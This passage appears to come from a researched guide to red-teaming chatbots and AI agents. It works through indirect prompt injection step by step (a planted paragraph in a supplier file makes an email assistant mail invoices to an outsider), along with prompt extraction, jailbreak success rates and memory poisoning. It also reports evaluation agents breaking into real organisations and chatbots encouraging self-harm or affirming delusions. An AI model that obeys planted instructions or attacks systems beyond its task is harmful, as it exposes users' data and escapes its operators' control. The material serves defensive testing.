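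Longer conversations also seem riskier. Peart and colleagues cite work by Kalinich and others, who inserted suicidal statements into real therapy transcripts at different points, up to 200 turns in. The later a statement appeared, the less reliably models flagged it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows.

OpenAI has since tried to fix this. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a conversation and adding "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious concerns from one conversation to another for a limited time. In OpenAI's own tests on long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise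 from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. OpenAI describes the summaries as part of ChatGPT, so a rented model may come without them.

Testers can examine how a chatbot's replies change over a long conversation without chatting for weeks. The software sends the model the whole conversation with each new message, so testers can prepare a long history, insert the same worrying message after 5, 50 and 200 turns, and compare the replies. At least some of the histories should come from real runs of the chatbot, because its earlier replies affect its later ones.

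### Agreement with delusions

A chatbot can also harm people by agreeing with them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled the messages, and two researchers checked by hand every message it flagged as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%.

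Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or enabled it in 9.9%, or about seven. For the 82 messages with violent thoughts, the paper gives both 33.3% and 17% as the share in which the chatbot encouraged violence, so that figure needs to be checked. These rates don't represent chatbot users in general. The participants came forward because something had gone wrong, and 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

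*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which appears to use the same logs, examines what kept the delusions going. Users could set off a delusion quickly, but the strongest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, and this influence lasted a long time. This fits the way chat software feeds a model's earlier replies back into it.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from an experiment. One language model played users with five kinds of vulnerability, such as psychosis or insecure attachment, and six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan. It held 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and another model scored how concerning the replies were. Scores rose as the conversations went on. The researchers then replaced the first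 seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue from there. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning for at least five more turns.

The simulated users were told to provoke failures, so their persistence may explain some of the rise. The replacement test is stronger evidence because the researchers compared it with a continuation of the same conversation in which they changed nothing. But scoring is a weakness in this kind of work. Clinicians who rated the same exchange agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41).

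In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from a stressed and isolated man who gradually becomes psychotic. Four trained psychology students rated the replies.

- Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the problem as a clinical one on day 3 and immediately advised the man to stop talking to it. Sterna and colleagues consider this premature.
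- GPT-5.1 Instant did so consistently from day 21, but never suggested taking a break from the chatbot.
- Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did so in the whole 30 days.

Each model had only one conversation, so in another run the models might recognise the problem on different days. Because the messages also became more alarming over the month, the experiment can't separate the effects of length and content. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the problem on day 6, while its predecessor never did.

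Chatbots are more likely to respond badly when a user words a harmful request indirectly. In one scenario from *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a user asks for help starting a commune or retreat that is really a cult, and all the models tested did badly. Testers who only play users with obviously strange beliefs would miss this failure.

It is cheaper for the retailer to start a new conversation after 30 messages and keep nothing between visits than to test for month-long delusions. The drawback is that the chatbot will also forget early signs of distress, but the limit will affect few customers, since returning a pair of shoes rarely takes more than 30 messages.

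### Users who attack the chatbot

Some users will try to make the chatbot reveal the retailer's instructions. The model receives those instructions and the user's messages together as text, so if it can quote the messages, it can usually quote the instructions too. Telling it to keep the instructions secret isn't enough, because a user might ask for a summary or a translation instead. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model will output any private information it receives.

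How much a leak matters depends on what the instructions contain. If they consist of the returns policy and a request to be polite, the retailer loses almost nothing. If they authorise a 10% discount for unhappy customers and 25% for anyone who threatens to leave, customers who learn this can threaten to leave just to get the larger discount. A leaked password would be worse. The retailer can find most of these problems by reading its own instructions, and can then remove anything it wouldn't want made public. If testers try to extract the text, they should compare the result with the original, because a model can produce plausible instructions that it was never given.

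Other users want something embarrassing to post online, such as the chatbot insulting the shop's customers, and a jailbreak may produce it. This mostly damages the retailer's reputation, and the damage is greater if the jailbreak was easy. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests that some resistance to reworded attacks mainly stops people who are just playing around, and shouldn't reassure anyone when the possible harm is severe. People can also fake a screenshot without using the chatbot, so the retailer needs logs of what the chatbot actually produced.

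A third group just wants a free language model. One student who gets the shop's chatbot to write an essay costs the retailer almost nothing. But at one cent per exchange, a script that sends 50,000 requests a day costs it €500. Limits on the length and number of messages prevent most of this, and an engineer can check them without a red team.

### When a car dealer's chatbot quotes a price

Chatbot output that is harmless in most conversations, such as a price, could be unacceptable in some contexts. The OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a car dealer's chatbot that quotes prices, which raises the question of whether such a quote would be legally binding.

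*Moffatt* offers a partial answer, at least for claims of that kind. Suppose a customer asks the price of a used hatchback, is told €9,000, and spends €150 on a train ticket to collect it, then finds that the price is €11,000. That customer relied on the answer much as Moffatt did. Someone who spends twenty messages persuading the chatbot to sell a new car for €1 would have trouble showing that their reliance was reasonable. Contract law may raise other questions, and the law differs between countries, so the dealer needs a lawyer's opinion. But ordinary customer questions probably deserve more of the testers' time than attempts to trick the chatbot.

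The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to start with a set of known attacks and remove those whose result the organisation would accept. The dealer might not care if someone gets its chatbot to write a poem about football. But testers should keep the discarded attacks because the context can change. If the dealer later lets the chatbot take deposits, a false price could lead straight to a payment.

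For the remaining attacks, severity depends on who the users are, what the company has told them about the chatbot, and, for dangerous information, how easily they could find it elsewhere. The chatbot fails a test if the harm is unacceptable given how likely someone is to send the input that caused it. Anyone can type into a public chatbot, so the OWASP AI Exchange treats the likelihood as high and assumes that attackers already know the published tricks. It also warns against dismissing a severe result just because it was rare in testing.

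### Three chatbots on the same model

Suppose the retailer, a health charity and a games company each rent the same model. The retailer uses it to help shoppers, the charity to provide health information, and the games company as a companion that teenagers can talk to every day. None of the three chatbots has tools or reads outside documents.

| | Shop help | Health information | Companion for teenagers |
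|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use | A few messages about a return | Questions about symptoms and medicines | Daily chats for months |
| Most likely victim | A customer who relies on a wrong policy | A patient who takes the wrong dose or delays treatment | A lonely or distressed teenager |
| What a hostile user wants | Discount rules, a screenshot, free use | Dangerous information that looks like medical advice | Sexual or violent content that the company blocks |
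| Who can judge the replies | Staff who know the policies | Clinicians | Clinicians and people who work with teenagers |
| Where to start testing | The costliest policy questions | Ordinary questions that leave out an important detail | Signs of distress scattered through a long history |

The shop's chatbot needs the least testing. A few days of policy questions, some test conversations in the role of a distressed customer and a careful reading of its instructions would cover most of the threats. The shop can set aside many jailbreaks, such as getting the chatbot to swear, because they harm nobody and give the user no useful information.

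The health charity can set aside far fewer threats than the retailer. Its chatbot's mistakes could put someone in hospital, while similar mistakes by the retailer's chatbot would lead to a refund, and readers have more reason to trust a health charity. Its testers should leave out relevant details, as patients do. For example, someone who asks about a painkiller may not mention that they already take blood thinners, so a good reply would include a question about other medicines. People also hint at suicidal thoughts instead of stating them. In a study that Peart and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit statements of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones.

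The companion chatbot has the most serious threat profile, even though it gives no advice about money or medicine. Its users are young, they come back every day, and the product works by making them feel attached to it. In simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues, users who wanted to depend on the chatbot were among those who got the most concerning replies. Moore and colleagues found that conversations went on more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. This is only a correlation, but a companion company would have a commercial reason to want longer conversations. Peart and colleagues report that Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits by several families over teenagers' suicides. California and New York now have rules for companion chatbots.

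The games company therefore needs tests with weeks of conversation history, which the retailer can skip. Before testing, it also has to decide what counts as a good reply, which will sometimes be telling the teenager to log off and talk to an adult. A product team that earns money from daily use shouldn't set that standard alone. People like the support workers in Peart's experiment should help set it.

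## Threats from assistants that read outside content and use tools

The retailer's email assistant could run on the same model as its customer chatbot, but it carries more risk for two reasons.

Strangers can give text to an email assistant's model by sending an email. Other assistants take in strangers' text through web pages, product reviews or shared documents.

A wrong output can also become an action. If the chatbot invents a refund deadline, the error does no harm until a customer reads it and relies on it. But when the email assistant outputs a command to send a file, ordinary software carries out the command, and the file may be sent before anyone reads the output.

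Reading outside content and using tools are each less risky alone than together. An assistant that reads strangers' email but can only display text might mislead its user. An assistant that sends email but takes input only from staff can make mistakes, and staff can misuse it. An assistant that both reads strangers' email and sends email may let a stranger act with an employee's permissions.

### From a planted paragraph to a sent email

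Suppose the retailer lets the assistant search the documents that suppliers upload, so that buyers can ask about prices and delivery terms. The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. An indirect prompt injection could then go through these steps:

1. Someone with a login to the supplier portal uploads a price list. One paragraph, perhaps in white text on a white page, contains instructions for an AI assistant.
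2. The retailer's software extracts the text, which removes the colour, and cuts it into passages. For each passage it computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, and stores both in an index.
3. Weeks later, a buyer asks about that supplier's delivery times. The software computes an embedding for the question and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. The planted paragraph is among them.
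4. The software combines the operator's instructions, the buyer's question and the passages, and sends all of it to the model.
5. The model follows the planted paragraph and outputs a tool call, a structured command to other software. This one searches the mailbox for invoices and sends them to an outside address.
6. The mail software checks that the buyer has permission to send mail, and sends the invoices. The buyer sees a normal answer about delivery times.

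The attack fails if any step fails. Suppose the planted paragraph turns up for 1 in 50 questions, the model follows it 2% of the time, and the mail software carries out every command. The attack then succeeds on 1 question in 2,500 (1/50 × 2/100). If the buyers ask 5,000 questions a week, the attacker gets about two batches of invoices a week from one uploaded file, even though the model ignores the paragraph 98% of the time. If the assistant had no permission to send mail outside the company, this attack would fail whatever the model did.

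### Why models follow instructions in data

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent do something harmful. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes it as the latest form of an old security problem, in which a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Today's agents generally have to take both in the same input.

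Older software had this problem when text from a web form ended up inside a database command. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Markers can show where an email begins and ends, and training can make a model less likely to follow instructions inside it, but nothing guarantees that the model will ignore those instructions.

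A strict separation would also make the assistant less useful. An employee who types "deal with the suppliers' emails" wants the assistant to act on some of the requests in those emails. "Please send the signed contract to our new accountant" might come from a supplier or a thief, and the wording alone doesn't show which.

Attacks that aim for a wrong result close to the user's own task seem to work better than attacks with an obviously unrelated goal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares the two in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces for testing agents. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks with a fixed, unrelated goal succeeded on the first try 0.8% of the time, and attacks with a nearby goal succeeded 13.7% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the rate rose from 0.7% to 3.4%. A tester who only tries to make an email assistant do something unrelated to the user's task could therefore miss that it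 can be made to put the wrong bank account in a payment request.

A model that can recognise an attack may still follow it. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on web pages with planted instructions. Each model classified the pages as safe or hostile in one run and carried out a user's task on them in another. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the planted instruction, it had flagged the same page as an attack in the classification run. Claude Sonnet 5 did both on about 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5.

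A separate filter could block pages before the assistant reads them, but false alarms are a problem. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general model in the detection test, wrongly flagged 14 to 15% of the clean pages. At that rate on email, the retailer would lose or delay about 140 of every 1,000 legitimate messages. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector that wrongly flagged only 1 to 7% of clean pages, depending on the page's format. They trained it on pages from the same collection as the test pages, so it may do worse on the retailer's email.

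### The search index and its access rights

The OWASP AI Exchange divides a retrieval system into five layers, and the model that writes the answer works only in the last.

| Layer | What happens there | What a test could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Software collects documents and extracts their text | An outsider's upload gets into the index, or a malformed file crashes the software |
| Indexing | Software splits the text into passages and stores them | Someone can alter the index, or deleted documents remain in it |
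| Retrieval | Software finds passages for each question | Staff receive passages from documents they have no right to open |
| Prompt assembly | Software combines the passages with instructions and the question | A forged author or date makes a passage seem more trustworthy |
| Generation and output | The model replies and software displays the reply | A planted instruction changes the answer, or a link in it leaks data |

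Access controls can fail without an attack. Suppose the index also contains personnel files, and the search software uses one account that can read everything. A warehouse worker who asks the assistant about pay might then learn a colleague's salary. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to query the index directly with different users' credentials and compare the results with the access rights in the original document system. If the index returns a passage the user isn't allowed to see, the system fails the test even if the model declines to use that passage. Testers who only chat with the assistant would see a refusal and might record a pass.

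The retailer also has to protect the index as carefully as the documents, because a thief who copies the index may be able to reconstruct text from the embeddings.

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing planted instructions by uploading a test document the same way real documents are added, checking that a search returns it, and only then checking whether the model acts on it. If the attack fails, the team knows which part stopped it. If the search never returned the planted paragraph, the test provides no evidence about the model. The team should also plant some instructions in less relevant documents, since search software sometimes returns unexpected passages.

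### Tools, memory and links between agents

The OWASP AI Exchange describes agents in four layers: the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure, and communication between agents. If a planted instruction redirects the model, the failure is in the reasoning layer. The infrastructure layer includes the agent's credentials and the logs of its actions, which the agent shouldn't be able to alter.

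Testers can check the tool layer by replacing the model with a script that always outputs a hostile command. A command to mail out customer records will go through if the retailer's only rule against it is a sentence in the assistant's instructions. This test needs few runs because it gives the same result every time.

Some tools wait for a person's approval, and testers need to check whether that person reviews each request before approving it. An employee who approves forty requests a day may stop reading them, and a request worded as urgent may get less attention than it should.

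Many assistants keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences, which can make an attack last. In *Bad Memory* (2026), researchers planted instructions in agents' memory files and tracked them across later sessions. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised an instruction to promote a brand and refused to follow it, but left the user to decide whether to delete it, so it remained in the next session. In tests that combined different attacks, planted instructions persisted 93% of the time with Opus 4.7 and 23% with GPT-5.2. The difference is large, though there were only ten trials for each combination.

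GPT-5.2 was not always safer. In one case it never carried out the planted instruction, but it also didn't identify the instruction as malicious and moved it to another file. Testers should therefore inspect the memory even when the model doesn't carry out an instruction. If the retailer later switches to a cheaper model, that model will read the same notes and might obey the instruction.

Links between agents can give an attacker access to a system that reads no outside content. For example, if the email assistant can pass requests to a purchasing agent that accepts them because they come from inside the company, a stranger's email could lead to an order. Testing the purchasing agent alone would miss this, so the red team has to test both agents and the messages between them.

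### Hijacking tests in 2025

In January 2025, CAISI published results from hijacking tests of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks. It used AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, the agent received a legitimate task and came across data containing a planted instruction.

The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model using some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the particular system.

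CAISI also looked at five harmful goals separately. They included sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious program, and stealing and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. On average, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on one try and 80% when CAISI repeated each one 25 times. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, almost all would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries, so some attacks must have kept failing while others worked easily. Running the malicious program was both easy and very damaging, which an average for all five goals would hide.

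*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger test, a public competition in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents used 22 models in 44 scenarios, and participants could attack them through the chat or through planted data.

| Type of failure | Attacks through the chat | Attacks through planted data |
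|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Attempts to cause prohibited actions succeeded almost nine times as often through planted data as through chat, although participants chose their own methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison. An assistant that resists a hostile user may still follow malicious instructions in an email the retailer receives.

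### Newer models and stronger attackers

Later models have improved. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, which was limited to attacks through planted data. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its reply. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of the user's summary.

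The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures can't be compared directly with the 27.1% from 2025, because the models, scenarios and definition of success differed. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since participants could see the whole conversation and knew which tools to target.

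But every model failed at least once, and attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on the other models. Attackers can therefore develop attacks on a strong model such as Opus 4.5 and reuse them elsewhere. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that more capable models weren't consistently more robust, so a company shouldn't choose a model for its agent by general ability alone.

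*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions, also found that newer models weren't always safer. GPT-5.4 was compromised in 12.6% of attacked runs, compared with 8.4% for the smaller and older GPT-5-Nano. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also compromised in 8.4% of attacked runs, but the share of users' tasks it completed fell from 75% to 53% under attack, so attackers who can't hijack an agent may still be able to stop it from working.

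Developers' own figures are lower. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of attacks placed in content that agents read. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but direct attacks also succeeded less often than indirect ones in the 2025 competition.

The most demanding of these tests comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents as attackers, with up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. The attackers always tried to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor, so a model couldn't pass just by spotting dangerous actions.

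Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66 of the 100 scenarios when another copy of Argon ran the attack. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10, and the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in one each. The Gemini models ran without the defences that Google normally puts around them, and the attackers could see the result of every try, which a stranger sending email usually can't do. These are worst-case results for the models, and a deployed product should do better.

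The stronger attacker succeeded in more scenarios. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack, Argon resisted the first 150 tries in all 100 scenarios. When Argon was both attacker and target, it resisted in 87. An unchanged assistant that passed a test last year may therefore fail the same kind of test now if the attacker is stronger.

### AI browsers

AI browsers read whatever pages a user visits and can act in the user's accounts. OpenAI launched one, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that several security researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the agent's behaviour. The browser company Brave had earlier disclosed a flaw in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, and warned that indirect prompt injection threatened all such products.

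These were researchers' demonstrations, but planted instructions are also common on real websites. Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at Perplexity, built most of their collection from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The collection includes 32,187 pages with planted instructions found on real sites.

When the researchers replayed those instructions unchanged against seven agents, each agent followed only 0.5% to 4% of them. They then had an automated attacker revise each instruction up to 63 times, using the agent's responses. The table shows five of the seven agents and separates attacks that changed only the agent's answer from those that changed something in an application, such as a file or message.

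| Model | Original instruction | After revision | Revised, answer only | Revised, change in an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% | 97% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 97% | 91% |

A retailer that tested its assistant with a list of known attacks would learn roughly what the first column shows. That would help it defend against careless attackers, but would reveal little about the risk from an attacker who can practise on a copy of the product. The last two columns are more encouraging for the strongest models, which were much harder to trick into changing something than into giving a wrong answer.

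Safeguards around the model help too. In a test of its Chrome extension, Anthropic found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. This is good evidence that browser agents can become much safer, but the result comes from Anthropic's tests in its own software. In Gray Swan's more general test, attackers still succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 tries. "Solved" seems too strong, especially as Opus 5 still followed some planted instructions whose goals were close to the user's task.

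### When the agent is the attacker

An agent can also attack a system without an outsider telling it to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The research organisation METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

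A threat profile may therefore need to list the agent itself as the actor, with the access its tools and credentials provide. An agent whose model is good at finding security flaws could gain further access. The retailer's email assistant is unlikely to break into another company, but if an employee tells it to clear a backlog, it might promise 300 customers refunds that nobody approved.

Before agreeing to test an agent, a team has to decide where the test will run. The OWASP AI Exchange advises using the same model version, tools and permissions as the live product. An agent with those permissions can do damage, so the team needs a copy of the system that behaves like the original but can't reach anything outside. Chen and colleagues ran their agents on copied pages, files and messages with invented private data, and reset everything before each attempt.

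The retailer could build something similar with a mail server that delivers nothing, credentials that work nowhere else, and logs the agent can't alter. An engineer should try to break out of this environment before the agent runs in it. If the retailer can't isolate a system well enough, it can still test the search index's access rights and send commands to copies of the tools. The full exercise should wait until the system can be isolated, even if it is high on the list.

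### Same model, different permissions

Suppose an attacker sends the retailer's staff 500 emails containing planted instructions, and the assistant's model follows 1% of the instructions it reads. The table shows four versions of the assistant, all using that model.

| What the assistant can do | Likely result of the 500 emails | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Improve text that staff type themselves | None, because it never reads the emails | Optional |
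| Read incoming mail and display plain summaries | About five misleading summaries | A short test |
| Also search the mailbox and draft replies for approval | About five drafts that may contain private data | A full test before wide use |
| Send those replies without approval | Private data from about five mailboxes goes to a stranger | Urgent, before anyone switches it on |

A test of the model alone would give the same result for all four versions. The last version is urgent because it has private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out, a combination that security specialists call the "lethal trifecta". Removing any of the three prevents this kind of theft but not every kind of harm. An assistant that can delete mail, for example, could destroy a mailbox without sending anything.

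Data can also leak through less obvious routes, such as images. If the third version displays images from web addresses in its drafts, a planted instruction could make the model put private data into such an address. The employee's software would then send the data when it loaded the image, before the employee had approved anything. An inventory entry that lists only the assistant's official tools would omit this route.

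The OWASP AI Exchange judges the severity of a successful attack on an agent by how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect lasts into later sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. All four can change while the model stays the same. For example, once the assistant can remember suppliers' preferences, a single hostile email can affect later sessions.

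A new setting can also make the same model easier to hijack. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The retailer couldn't use the coding result to skip testing an assistant that clicks through its order system.

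An administrator can often make such a change with one checkbox, without a new contract, a new model or any work by a developer. The red team therefore needs to hear about new permissions before they take effect. If the team has no time to test the assistant that week, the retailer can keep the approval step until it does.

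## Which systems laws and standards require to be tested

The retailer's most urgent system to test is an email assistant that can send replies without approval, yet no AI law specifically requires the retailer to test it. Duties under AI laws usually depend on the size of the model, what people use the system for, how it interacts with them, or the sector of the organisation that runs it. They rarely depend on who can give the system input or which tools it can use. Most of these duties require ordinary testing, a notice to users or a written plan, and few include adversarial testing, meaning testing with deliberate attacks.

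### Model size

The EU's AI Act has the plainest requirement for adversarial testing. *Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers (roughly, developers) of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and systemic risk means its abilities could affect health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

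The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For language models, a common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on the same number of tokens would take about 8 × 10²³ operations, roughly a twelfth of the threshold.

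Size is a convenient trigger because a developer can calculate it before testing the model, but it's only a rough guide to danger. An image generator far below the threshold can produce a fake nude of a colleague. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model isn't one.

Article 55 requires the developer to red-team the model, so the retailer that rents it doesn't have to. Fine-tuning is unlikely to change that. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Fine-tuning on a few thousand photos from old advertising campaigns would take far less.

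The US has no federal law like Article 55. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore need adversarial testing in the EU but fall below California's threshold. Developers of models covered by the California law must, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, publish how they assess catastrophic risks and summarise the results when they release a new model. Developers choose which tests to run. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027.

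The federal government relies on developers to cooperate with testing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House has completed a voluntary framework for testing whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. An executive order of 2 June had set the deadline, and officials were discussing next steps in early August. The tests measure what a model could do to other people's systems, so the retailer could learn little from a good result about whether its own assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email.

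### Use of the system

The AI Act classifies some systems as high-risk based on their intended use, regardless of model size. According to the National Law Review's summary, Annex III lists uses such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Many high-risk systems are traditional machine-learning systems, such as models that rank job applicants.

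Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Its fifth paragraph, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, lists much the same attacks as the research on traditional models: poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Providers must take measures against these "where appropriate". According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a summary with no legal force, the measures should suit the system's risks and context.

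But Article 15 doesn't require anyone to test systems with these attacks. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before release, against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but a provider could choose metrics that involve no attacker. For example, the supplier of a CV screener could test its accuracy on last year's applicants and learn nothing about how it handles applicants who copy the job advert into their CVs in white text. The supplier would have trouble showing that the screener resists this trick without trying it, so Article 15 may lead to adversarial testing in practice. Regulators haven't yet had to decide how much testing is enough.

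The European Union's testing requirements for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Lawmakers blamed delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

The rules cover a high-risk system already on the market at those dates only if its design later changes significantly. A CV screener that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years if its supplier avoids such changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption doesn't make older systems safer, and it gives suppliers a reason to delay improvements that would count as significant changes.

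The amended Act also treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if the system is covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and meets that law's conditions. The supplier still has to meet the separate requirements on accuracy and robustness.

Outside checks will be rare for the uses in Annex III. The new list of specialities for outside assessors includes only one of those uses, biometrics, so the supplier of a hiring model will normally assess its own compliance. A buyer may therefore get a product that no independent tester has attacked.

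A company can also take on a provider's duties by changing a system's purpose. If the retailer used a general chatbot to screen job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's supplier would then have to explain known limitations and failure modes and give the retailer technical access for testing. The supplier could avoid these duties by stating clearly beforehand that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, so the retailer should look for such a statement before signing.

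OMB's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) gave US federal agencies until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing before deployment that reflects real-world conditions. High-impact AI is AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. If an agency can't see a supplier's code or data, it can test by sending queries and examining the answers. The memorandum doesn't require red-teaming, and it doesn't bind private companies. It could cover an IRS model that selects tax returns for audit, but it would not cover a similar model at a private insurer.

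### Type of interaction

Rules for systems that talk to people mostly require disclosure. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it's obvious. It also requires a machine-readable mark on synthetic audio, images, video and text. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add the mark, and newer systems had to comply from August. A tester can easily check for the disclosure and the mark, but a chatbot that has both can still give false answers, such as a made-up refund deadline.

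California and New York go further for companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and they must remind certain users (in California, those they know to be minors) at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Neither law requires red-teaming, but an operator can hardly know whether its procedure works in a long conversation without testing it in one. California's definition excludes bots used only for customer service, so the retailer's chatbot would be exempt even though some of its customers will be in distress.

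China's rules for human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft, which China's internet regulator published in December 2025, defined these as services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. It required providers to carry out a security assessment when they launched such a service, and again when it reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It also required a person to take over when a user clearly spoke of suicide. This assessment is broader than a disclosure rule, but it doesn't necessarily include red-teaming.

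### Images that EU law bans

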